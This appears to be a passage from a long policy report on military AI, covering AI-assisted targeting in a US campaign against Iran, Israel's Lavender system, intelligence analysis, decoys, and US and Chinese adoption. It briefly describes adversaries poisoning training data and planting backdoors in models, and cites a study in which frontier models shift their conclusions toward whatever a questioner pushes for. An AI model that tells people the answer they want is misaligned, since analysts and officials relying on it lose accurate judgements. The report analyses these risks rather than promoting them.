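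The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its inquiry into the Iran school strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

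Speed makes bad data more dangerous even when the error rate stays the same. If one target in a hundred is wrong, a force that strikes 342 targets a day makes three or four mistakes, and one that strikes 5,000 makes 50. If reviewers also have less time for each target, the error rate is likely to rise.

### An earlier warning from Gaza

This problem had already arisen in Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to bomb. Abraham's sources said that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean some 3,700 people. They also said that an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to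 identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved every strike but exercised very little judgement. Israel also produced these targets without a large language model like Claude, so a state does not need to lead in frontier models to produce targets faster than its officers can responsibly review them.

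### Did speed win anything?

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes on Iran but did not bring strategic success. He compares counting targets to counting sorties and bombs in Vietnam, where the totals reached the hundreds of thousands and the United States still lost the war. He adds that faster targeting did not fundamentally change how America fights, because it used the same kinds of aircraft and missiles against the same kinds of target as before.

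American commanders judge the war by what they destroyed. In the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), Caine says the force took 38 days to achieve its three military objectives, which targeted Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defence industry. By the Pentagon's count, the force sank more than 90% of Iran's regular fleet and attacked about 90% of its weapons factories. Commanders also argue that choosing new targets within minutes kept Iran from repairing the damage.

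The speed of the early strikes plausibly mattered in particular. *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs, 2026) shows Iranian missile and drone launches dropping steeply in the first four days, and Central Command put the fall at more than 90% by 25 March. A launcher destroyed on the first day cannot fire on the second, so a thousand strikes in one day can prevent more launches than a thousand spread over a week. However, launches can also fall because crews are hiding or saving missiles, and many of the first day's targets came from the old target list.

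The terms of the April ceasefire suggest that both sides could be right. Iran agreed to negotiate and to allow ships two weeks of safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. This only restored passage that the war had interrupted, and Iran could still use the strait to bargain after losing most of its navy. The Pentagon also said it had achieved its goal of ensuring that Iran would never have nuclear weapons, but Caine claimed only that the strikes had significantly degraded Iran's ability to build one. Ensuring that it never would depended on the talks.

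AI's contribution is harder still to judge, because nobody can rerun the war without it. Without AI, the United States would still have had control of the air, Israel as a partner and targets prepared over decades. It would probably have needed more staff and hit fewer mobile launchers. The total number of targets struck is a poor measure of that difference. Better measures would be the time between detecting a launcher and hitting it, and the share of launchers that escaped, both compared with earlier campaigns.

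Speed could have a larger strategic effect in a war over Taiwan. Manson reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, wants to use large numbers of autonomous and other systems to hold off a Chinese invasion for a month, giving more American forces time to arrive and diplomats time to work. An invasion fleet would present many moving targets in a short period, and sinking enough of them would directly achieve the political aim of keeping China off the island. But China is much more able than Iran was to jam American drones and attack the satellites and networks that feed Maven, and American aircraft might not control the sky.

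## What does AI change in intelligence analysis?

Intelligence agencies collect far more images, intercepted messages and documents than their staff can review. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, has added more than 200 satellites in two years, according to its director's speech *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities* (Scolese, 2026). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) expects its incoming data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, a statement to Congress (Bredenkamp, 2026). In GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, the NRO's William Adkins describes the job as finding "more needles in bigger haystacks" without enough people to search them.

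AI has clearly increased the amount of material agencies can process. There is much less evidence that it helps them predict what a rival will do next. For many tasks, good sensors and secret sources matter more than the newest model.

### What agencies use AI for

The best-documented use of AI is finding objects in images. The NRO gives analysts software that recognises hundreds of classes of object. Whitworth (2025), speaking as NGA's director in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said the agency's part of Maven produces millions of detections a day. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts using Maven sorted through 40% more imagery in a year. If the amount of data triples in six years, it grows by about 20% a year, which would offset a single 40% gain in about two years.

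For translation and search, there is evidence that intelligence agencies are adopting AI, but not of results. The CIA ran about 300 AI projects in 2025, some of them for translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The agency has not said how accurate the translations are. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The agency expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster". The NRO is fielding AI agents that turn plain-English requests into queries across its own tools and outside sources.

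The most precise figures come from routine summarising and sorting. One NGA system, which sorts 1,100 messages a day about safety at sea, cut processing time by about 65% and data-entry errors by 35%. Another, which extracts information about ports from images, notices and websites, cut data preparation time by 90%. The heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said in 2024 that their agencies used AI for summarising and for finding key information "in a sea of data", according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*.

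Speeding up one step speeds up the whole job by less. Whitworth said that NGA used to need about two months to make a map and now needs 20 minutes, which is at least 900 times faster even counting only working hours. But the agency made 7,500 maps of Latin America in about seven and a half weeks instead of an estimated seven and a half years, which is only about 52 times faster. Either fewer people worked on the maps, or other steps now take most of the time.

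Intelligence agencies were linking records from different sources before today's AI models existed. During the wars after the September 2001 attacks, the NRO's Red Dot program combined intercepted signals with satellite images to find probable locations of roadside bombs. It warned troops almost immediately, and Scolese credits it with saving countless lives. Privacy International thinks agencies now probably use AI to map relationships between people and track their movements, but it had to piece this together from leaks, procurement notices and public statements.

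The CIA used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that nobody at the agency helped write it. The CIA has not said what the report was about or how good it was. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgments and check drafts against the agency's standards, while analysts do the thinking.

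A public test suggests that drafting is much harder for models than sorting. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes the test, which followed the real workflow of cyber threat analysts. The models first judged which of 488 articles were relevant, then searched 55 web pages for details, and finally wrote a report. They did the first step adequately and got worse at each later one. None wrote an acceptable report when it was hard to work out who was behind an attack. The test included models of GPT-4's generation, which are several generations old, so the best current models may well do better, though the order of difficulty is more likely to have lasted than the scores.

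Warning means telling leaders about an attack or crisis before it happens. The NRO wants software that combines several streams of reports and alerts officials to unusual activity. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reviews research on forecasting, a related skill. In a 2024 test, expert human forecasters were substantially better than language models on questions whose answers were not yet known. A 2025 study found that models changed their forecasts too little when new evidence arrived. Both results are too old to be a good guide to current models. Testing newer models on past wars is unreliable because a model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to ignore that knowledge does not reliably work.

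Most figures from inside the agencies come from their directors, who also have budgets to defend. These figures measure time saved or material processed, and none measures how many threats analysts found with AI that they would otherwise have missed.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an agency searches a million vehicles for 100 missile launchers, using a detector that finds 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The detector will find 99 launchers, but it will also flag 9,999 of the other 999,900 vehicles, so only about 1% of its alerts will be real.

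The detector is still very useful. It has narrowed a million vehicles to about 10,000, and a vehicle on the list is roughly 100 times as likely to be a launcher as one picked at random. But analysts have to check the list. At one minute per alert, that would take 21 of them a full eight-hour day, and by then many of the launchers would have moved.

A second sensor can remove most of the false alerts if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose the agency also has a radio receiver that is exactly as accurate as the camera, and keeps only the vehicles that both flag. The receiver flags 98 of the 99 launchers but only 1% of the 9,999 false alerts, or about 100. About half of the remaining alerts are real, and one analyst can check them all in a little over three hours.

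| Method | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Three independent sensors | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors, with a tenth of the first one's false alerts always fooling the second | 98 | 1,090 | 8% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alerts | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
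| One sensor, after a source narrows the search to 10,000 vehicles | 99 | 99 | 50% |

Combining sources helps much only if their errors are largely independent. The same fuel truck may look like a launcher in images from two cameras, and the table shows that even a modest overlap in errors removes most of the benefit. A camera and a radio receiver are less likely to produce the same error, which helps to explain why Red Dot combined images with signals.

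Collecting more of the same data does not solve the problem. If the agency searched ten million vehicles that still included only 100 launchers, it would get the same 99 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones. A spy who reveals which bases the launchers use could help far more, because analysts could then ignore 99% of the vehicles. In this example, that improves the alerts as much as adding a second sensor, and much more than cutting the detector's false alerts to a tenth.

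The figures are invented, but any search for something rare, such as mobile nuclear missiles, has the same problem. It is harder when nobody can check the answer. Scolese admits that when software combines data from several sensors, its conclusions "are not always immediately verifiable".

### Does cheap prediction make people more valuable?

A launcher alert gives a probability, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) argues that AI makes this human part of the work more important. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, which can be about the present, such as whether a blurred shape is a launcher. Judgment means deciding what each outcome is worth, including how bad each kind of mistake would be.

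Goldfarb and Lindsay expect demand for good data and human judgment to rise as machine prediction becomes easier to obtain, just as demand for butter rises when bread gets cheaper. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), they warn that there may not be enough of either in war.

Deciding how to act on an alert takes judgment about the harm a mistake would do. Troops who received a Red Dot alert could sensibly avoid a road even if the alert was probably false, because a mistake would only mean a detour. But if a commander bombed every vehicle that the single sensor in the example flagged, 99 out of 100 strikes would hit the wrong vehicle. Software can calculate these odds, but it cannot settle how many wrong strikes a government should accept.

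Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI's role in a job to depend on how much data is available and how difficult the judgments are. Logistics usually has plentiful data and clear goals, so machines can take over much of it. Strategy has little data and difficult choices, so it stays with people. Intelligence has plentiful data but requires difficult judgments, so they expect analysts to work alongside the software and put a lot of effort into guiding and checking it.

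Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about narrow systems that recognise patterns. Today's models can also plan a search, run it and revise the plan, which is work they assigned to people. The NRO wants "collection agents" to watch for gaps in what the agency knows and help direct satellites to fill them. *Before the Action* (2026) describes a test in which 15 models propose hypotheses for 988 cases. In one version, a model can choose among 12 methods adapted from intelligence work, such as analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst compares the evidence with every rival explanation instead of seeking support for a favourite. Lindsay has asked, in remarks that Georgia Tech published, when machines will automate judgment and whether they can automate all of it.

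Agents weaken the claim that people must choose the data and the questions. The data remains just as valuable, because an agent cannot read a message that nobody intercepted. A government must also still decide how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks, even if an agent then applies that decision repeatedly. Good judgment could therefore become more valuable while agencies need fewer people to exercise it. The Army's exercises with Maven, which needed far fewer people for targeting, suggest this.

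A model that reasons well may also be too willing to agree with the person asking. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) describes a test of 14 frontier models on artificial data with known answers. The models that were most accurate when asked neutrally were often the most easily swayed when the researchers pushed for a particular conclusion. Intelligence agencies already have this problem with people when ministers make clear which answer they want. Choosing a model by accuracy alone could make the problem worse, so agencies should also ask each model the same question with different slants and see whether the answer changes.

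People may not catch the errors. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, according to Defense One (2026). The article also quotes a researcher who worries that models encourage step-by-step reasoning and discourage experienced analysts from following a hunch, which sometimes helps them notice a rare exception. The concern is plausible, but the Wharton finding is better evidence of a problem because it comes from observing users.

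### Finding a tank is easier than reading a mind

In intelligence analysis, it is much harder to tell whether generative AI has given a good answer than whether software has correctly detected an object, according to *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College. If detection software reports a tank in a field, an analyst can in principle check whether it is there, and engineers can retrain the software if it was wrong.

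Intentions are even harder to determine, because a leader who moves an army to a border may not have decided whether to attack. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commercial satellite images showed its troops gathering. Several European governments still doubted that Putin would order an invasion, and detecting tanks more accurately would not have settled that question.

AI can help predict an attack indirectly, since preparations for war leave traces. An army preparing to attack moves fuel, ammunition and medical supplies, and software can search for all of these at once. But an army that is bluffing may move them too. Models also have much less data for predicting invasions than for recognizing trucks, because there are millions of pictures of trucks but few invasions, each with different causes. The best evidence of a decision to attack is often an intercepted order or a source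 close to the leader. AI could find that order among a million messages within minutes, provided the agency had collected it.

### Fooling the machine

Opponents can react to AI by making themselves harder to recognise. Steckler recounts how US Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In Ukraine, both armies use inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat. Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted this kind of reaction, arguing that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will change the problem.

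Decoys can undo much of the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose the enemy in the launcher example puts out 300 decoys that look right to the camera and give off the right radio signals. If each sensor flags 99% of them, they add about 294 false alerts, and the share of alerts that are real falls from a half to a fifth. A cheap plywood copy would not trigger the radio sensor, because it transmits nothing, so using several kinds of sensor forces the enemy to build more expensive decoys. Watching for longer also helps, since a launcher that has not moved or received fuel for a month is probably fake.

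An enemy can also attack the data. If it learns how an agency trains its detector, it can try to plant misleading examples, or it can feed false reports into sources that the agency's models process every day. Open internet material is the most exposed because anyone can publish there. Steckler writes that China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting enemy data, exploiting weaknesses in algorithms and striking the infrastructure that stores and carries data.

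Chinese officers have similar fears about their own systems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers connected with the Chinese military. The articles' writers worried about scarce data, commanders who don't understand AI, backdoors (hidden ways into a system), and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what fits the existing picture. RAND cautions that such articles may not reflect what Chinese units do. Still, if both militaries come to rely on AI analysis, each will have more reason to deceive the other's software, and a surprise could be worse for a side that trusts its software too much.

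### Better models or better sources?

A lead of a few months in models probably matters less for intelligence than the quality of the data an agency collects. Detecting vehicles does not depend on the newest language models, and even the older models in the cyber test could sort articles adequately. The United States has a large advantage in collection, and a rival with an equally good model would still lack its images and past reports. By early 2025 NGA stored more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud and had begun training the best commercial models on its own past reports.

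American forces do not use all of their data well. According to Steckler, an Army project manager said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape" for training AI, and the Navy was capturing only a tiny share of the data its warships produced. Better labelling might therefore help some American units more than a better model would.

The strongest models should matter most for long searches through intercepts and for reports that combine conflicting evidence, since weaker models failed at those tasks. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all models", though he thought none could replace its analysts' creative thinking. If a country with few satellites or spies used a leading model to anticipate its rivals' moves as well as the United States does, that would be good evidence that models can make up for poor sources.

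Commercial satellites and open-weight models give small states some abilities that only great powers once had. A coastal state can buy images of its waters and run a detection model on them to look for foreign fishing boats. It can also use a downloaded language model to sort its own secret documents. In 2024, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency delivered more than 325 million unclassified images, many of them commercial, through a web service for American agencies and foreign partners.

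Access to those images depends on the supplier. In March 2025, Washington suspended Ukraine's use of the same web service for several days during a political dispute. A small state can reduce this risk by buying from companies in several countries, but it cannot buy the intercepted phone calls of a rival's general staff. It may also struggle to tell whether a downloaded model contains a backdoor.

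A small state also has fewer analysts to check false alerts, so it gains most when it already knows roughly where to look. Many small states know their own coast and their neighbours' bases very well. In the launcher example, an agency with one modest detector and a good idea of which 10,000 vehicles to search would do as well as an agency with two sensors and no such knowledge.

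## Why are armed forces slow to turn new models into capability?

Targeting staffs and intelligence agencies have gained the most from AI, and they work mainly at desks, with fast networks and large stores of data. Few soldiers or sailors work like that, and bringing a new technology to the rest of a military can take years. The Cipher Brief, an American national security site, concludes that a lead of a few months in models is "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to absorb AI. But even when adoption is slow, the leader keeps its head start unless the follower's military adopts AI faster.

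### How long does the leader have a capability to itself?

The leader has exclusive use of a new capability for *L* + *b* − *a* months, where *L* is how far the follower's models lag behind the leader's, *b* is how long the follower takes to adopt a model, and *a* is how long the leader takes. In a hypothetical case where the lag is six months and the leader takes 24 months to adopt, the leader has no exclusive use if the follower adopts in 18 months, and 12 months of it if the follower takes 30.

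Adoption times are much less certain than the model lag, partly because there is no agreed definition of when a military has adopted a system. Claude became part of Maven in late 2024 and helped American staff process targets in Iran in February 2026, which suggests an adoption time of about 15 months. Counting from Maven's start in 2017 gives nearly nine years. Outsiders cannot date the same steps for any Chinese system. An estimate of *b* − *a* could therefore be wrong by years, while estimates of the model lag are probably wrong by only a few months.

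Both ways of counting are useful, because adoption has a slow part and a quicker part. A military has to connect its data, train its staff and change its procedures before any model is of much use. After that groundwork, it can switch to a newer model faster, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude in about seven months. If both sides finish the groundwork, they should adopt each new model quickly and in about the same time, and the period of exclusive use should again roughly equal the model lag. A lead in models may therefore matter more to armed forces in ten years than it does now.

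### Eight barriers in the American military

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as a case study. The table includes his view of how each would change in a major war. His judgements are based on history and interviews, not measurements.

| Barrier | What slows adoption | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Models that fit on a drone are less accurate than those in a laboratory | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
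| Cultural | Officers prefer familiar equipment and tactics | Resistance fades after early setbacks |
| Bureaucratic | Rules for budgets and contracts take years to work through | Eases quickly |
| Political | Congress protects old programmes and the jobs they provide | Eases first |
| Industrial | Factories are too few and depend on Chinese parts | Output grows, but missing parts take years to replace |
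| Testing | Officials need proof that a system works in combat conditions | Speeds up, but some minimum standard remains |
| Integration | Units need training, supplies and new ways of fighting | Stays slow |
| Oversight | People have to approve missions and the use of force | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep their authority |

Software avoids the industrial barrier except for its need for data centres, but it faces the other seven. Object-recognition software running on a drone's own small processor performs about 30% worse than the best laboratory versions of the same software.

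The Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones is the clearest case of the cultural barrier. In Iraq in 2006, a task force teamed Apache attack helicopters with drones, and a commander there says the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%. In 2014 the Army tried to build on this with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone. It treated the drone as an assistant to the helicopter pilot rather than looking for new ways of fighting with both. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle, so some units left theirs behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the programme until 2025, and one squadron won an award partly for persisting with it.

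Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory predicts that a force will resist an innovation that threatens its main job, but here the Army also kept one that did not work. Officers had little reason to report failure, because the Army promoted people who reported success. An army with the same habits could give every unit an AI model and not find out for years that nobody relied on it.

Bureaucracy slowed Replicator, a 2023 programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small exploding drones that cost about $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on the programme blamed its reliance on the individual services for money and contracts. Separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and warhead. Politics can cause just as much delay. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade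 to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on a better one, but congressional committees have repeatedly blocked it.

American procurement can be fast. In the summer of 2025, a company with perhaps fifteen employees won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. LUCAS was simple and filled a role that forces already understood, which may largely explain why it reached them so quickly.

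The case closest to the use of frontier models comes from the US Navy's 2024 fight against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. A defence official told Steckler that a warship's captain postponed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. The software was ready, but the crew had not had enough training or guidance to trust it, so the captain may well have been right to wait.

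### Which barriers prevent failures?

War removes some barriers quickly. Within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States set up a War Production Board with sweeping power over industry. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve unmanned systems and can now do it in as little as two weeks. Integrating new systems into the armed forces is harder to speed up. Washington agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have F-16 fighters, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to use them consistently. A war over Taiwan could end in less time than that, so the side that had already trained with its AI systems would have a large advantage.

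Testing is slow, but it also prevents failures. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet in 2020 even after six years of tests, which weakens the case for less testing. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy.

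How much testing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure could do. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a system went wrong, "we simply stop using it". That is sensible for a cheap drone with a human pilot, but not for software that recommends targets, because a mistake can kill civilians before anyone stops using it. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them. In May 2025, however, the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and the office's budget by 80%.

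### The Pentagon's plan to move faster

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is an attempt to remove several of these barriers at once. The memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Its main orders concern models, rules and data:

- **New models.** The military should have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a main criterion for buying them.
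- **Barrier removal.** A board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law, including requirements for testing, security approval, contracting and hiring.
- **Data sharing.** Each part of the department must list its data for the chief digital and AI office. Anyone who refuses that office's request for data has seven days to justify it.
- **Seven lead projects.** These range from drone swarms to AI agents for planning battles. Each had to give a first demonstration within six months.

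The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* supports the plan but identifies three ways it could fail. Sharing data more widely lets a spy who gains access steal more. Installing each new model within 30 days could increase the Pentagon's dependence on a few suppliers. The think tank considers enforcement the hardest problem, because offices that benefit from the old rules may ignore the new ones.

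The 30-day target looks ambitious given the history of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), after ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. The wait of almost nine months was longer than most estimates of China's lag in models. However, staff had Gemini throughout, and updating an approved product should take less time than approving a new supplier.

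The Pentagon moved faster on its most secret networks, where it increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models from one to eight on 1 May, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The need to replace Claude probably contributed to this as much as the strategy did. But the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its lead projects, and by mid-August it had made no statement about their status.

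### Users are not the same as changed operations

GenAI.mil has spread quickly. James Mazol, a senior official, said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). At the start of Trump's second term, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. Two days after Mazol's statement, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Unless usage jumped within days, the two figures probably count different things, because the users in one week cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the service.

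Much of this use is office work. Vincent gives filling in travel forms as an example of what staff can do with ChatGPT, and Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials boasted of using GenAI.mil for that purpose. Such use can still be valuable, because an officer who saves an hour a day on forms has more time to train soldiers, and people who use a model every day learn where it fails. But a military could save millions of hours this way without changing how it fights.

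Maven is closer to operations, and Harper also reported in September that more than 100,000 people use it. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the task force has been streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps, which may be another link to operations. A useful measure would compare how long a headquarters takes to plan an operation, how many staff it needs, and how good the plan is, with and without the new tools. Hegseth's memo ordered officials to measure AI's effect on missions as well as its use, but so far they have mostly talked in public about users.

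The Pentagon's oversight staff has not kept up with its use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the number of reported AI uses in the department at 378 as of February. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts at that time. In September 2025, an earlier GAO recommendation that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining who belongs to its AI workforce was still open.

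Kane and Chaudhry argue that too little testing could slow adoption. If nobody has found out where a model fails, its users will learn not to trust it and will work around it. The warship captain's decision fits their argument. Automation bias could instead make users trust a model too much. In either case, with a 30-day deadline and too few testers, models could be installed on time but not used well.

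### What the Chinese military says it is doing

Most public evidence about Chinese military AI comes from what officers and researchers write. For RAND, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers. They also read news reports and speeches by senior officers, partly to check whether the ideas in the journals had reached real units.

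The main priority in these publications is a faster kill chain. Researchers work on recognising targets, combining data from land, sea, air and space, coordinating groups of drones, and keeping all of these connected when an enemy jams the signals. The second priority is logistics, including fully automated warehouses and software that predicts when equipment will break.

RAND found much better evidence that the Chinese military has adopted AI in logistics than in combat. Local army, navy and air force units all report using AI to manage warehouses, but RAND found only concepts for faster combat decisions and cooperation between autonomous systems. The military may still have such systems, since it has good reasons to publicise its logistics work and hide its targeting systems. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that a single operator at a military university could control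 more than 200 drones, though a university test is still far from regular use by ordinary units.

Chinese writers also admit that data is scarce and AI is poorly understood, and they propose remedies. Researchers suggest using simulated data and algorithms that need fewer examples for air combat and underwater operations, where they lack real data. One proposal for teaching officers about AI is to lend military staff to large civilian projects, where they would work with AI before returning to their units.

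The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes a Georgetown University study of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence research institutes dominated, but a growing number of newer suppliers also won work. The notices show that the military is buying AI from a wide range of sources but, like the number of GenAI.mil users, not what difference it has made. The number of notices also cannot be compared with GAO's 378 American uses, because one use can involve many contracts.

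### Does China adopt faster?

The case for a Chinese advantage rests mainly on China's institutions. Under military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of directing civilian technology to the armed forces, a commercial product can move into military use through established channels. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic adds that the Chinese state can set technical standards directly and fund AI for years without waiting for a crisis. China also largely avoids two of Steckler's barriers, because it makes most of the world's drones and many of their parts, and it has no independent legislature that can keep an old aircraft in service.

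Ruzic compares three systems of military procurement. Western procurement prioritizes reliability, legal compliance and low risk, and typically takes five to ten years to bring a weapon from concept to use. Russia sends imperfect weapons to the front and improves them based on combat results. China, in his view, combines Western technical depth with Russian speed. He puts the adaptation cycles of America's adversaries at six to 18 months.

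These figures are not directly comparable, because developing a new weapon takes longer than modifying an existing one in any country. The short cycles also come largely from a war in which Russia and Ukraine had to adapt or lose ground, and China has not been in that position. Ruzic acknowledges that he inferred how the Chinese system works from outside indicators, because its workings are hidden. He is also generous to the Pentagon when he cites Replicator as evidence that it can field systems in 18 to 24 months, since the program delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands.

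China's military also has weaknesses that adopting companies' technology faster would not fix. It has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has little combat data for training models and few officers who have seen plans fail in combat. Hegseth's memo lists two decades of combat data among America's main advantages. That advantage is limited because most of the data comes from wars against much weaker opponents, and neither country has recent data from a large naval war.

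Command culture may be a more serious problem. The Chinese military uses the phrase "five incapables" for those of its officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. RAND suggests that China might use advanced AI to make up for these shortcomings. This could work for routine decisions, where a reasonable plan delivered quickly is better than none. But an officer who cannot judge a situation will also struggle to tell when the software's assessment is wrong, and an officer who waits for orders will not act sooner just because a recommendation arrives faster.

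The evidence is therefore too weak to say which military adopts AI faster overall. China probably has an advantage in buying and manufacturing, and the United States in experience of using AI during operations. If ordinary Chinese brigades regularly used a new commercial model in exercises within a year of its release, and changed their plans because of it, that would be strong evidence for Ruzic's view.

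### Could AI agents shorten adoption?

AI agents can do some of the work of adoption, such as writing the software that connects a model to an old database, labeling data, drafting security paperwork and generating test cases. GenAI.mil's users had built 100,000 agents by April 2026, according to Harper, though that figure doesn't measure how much work the agents did.

How much time AI agents save depends on how much of the delay comes from software and paperwork. Suppose adoption takes 24 months, and half of that is software and paperwork. If agents do that half four times as fast, it shrinks from 12 months to three, and the whole process takes 15 months. Even if agents did it instantly, the other 12 months would remain. Agents cannot supply a missing battery or make Congress retire an aircraft, and commanders usually come to trust a system by seeing it work in training.

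Faster adoption would also change who benefits from a lead in models. The table uses a six-month model lag and invented adoption times.

| Effect of agents | Leader's adoption | Follower's adoption | Exclusive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 18 months | 0 months |
| Both adopt in half the time | 12 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| Only the leader adopts in half the time | 12 months | 18 months | 12 months |
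| Both adopt in one month | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months |

A follower benefits less from having a faster organisation as both sides' adoption times shrink. If agents made adoption almost immediate, the leader would have each new capability to itself for about as long as its companies stayed ahead. The third row is possible if only the leader's agents are good enough to do this work, but that advantage would probably be temporary because the follower would soon have similar agents.

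Agents also need a great deal of compute. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that it scared him that people were putting AI into everything, because the department lacked the capacity to run it. He wants staff to choose models no larger than a task requires. A chip shortage would limit China's military more, but the Pentagon cannot assume it will have enough chips for every unit that wants agents.

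## Does a lead in models spread to the wider economy?

An army that never uses a frontier model can still gain from one, because armies depend on what the rest of the economy produces. A richer country collects more tax at the same rates, can build more ships and shells in a long war, and has more engineers to recruit. These gains build up slowly. If AI makes one of two equal economies grow half a percentage point faster each year, that economy will be about 10% larger after 20 years. Its defence budget will also be about 10% larger if both countries spend the same share of their output on defence.

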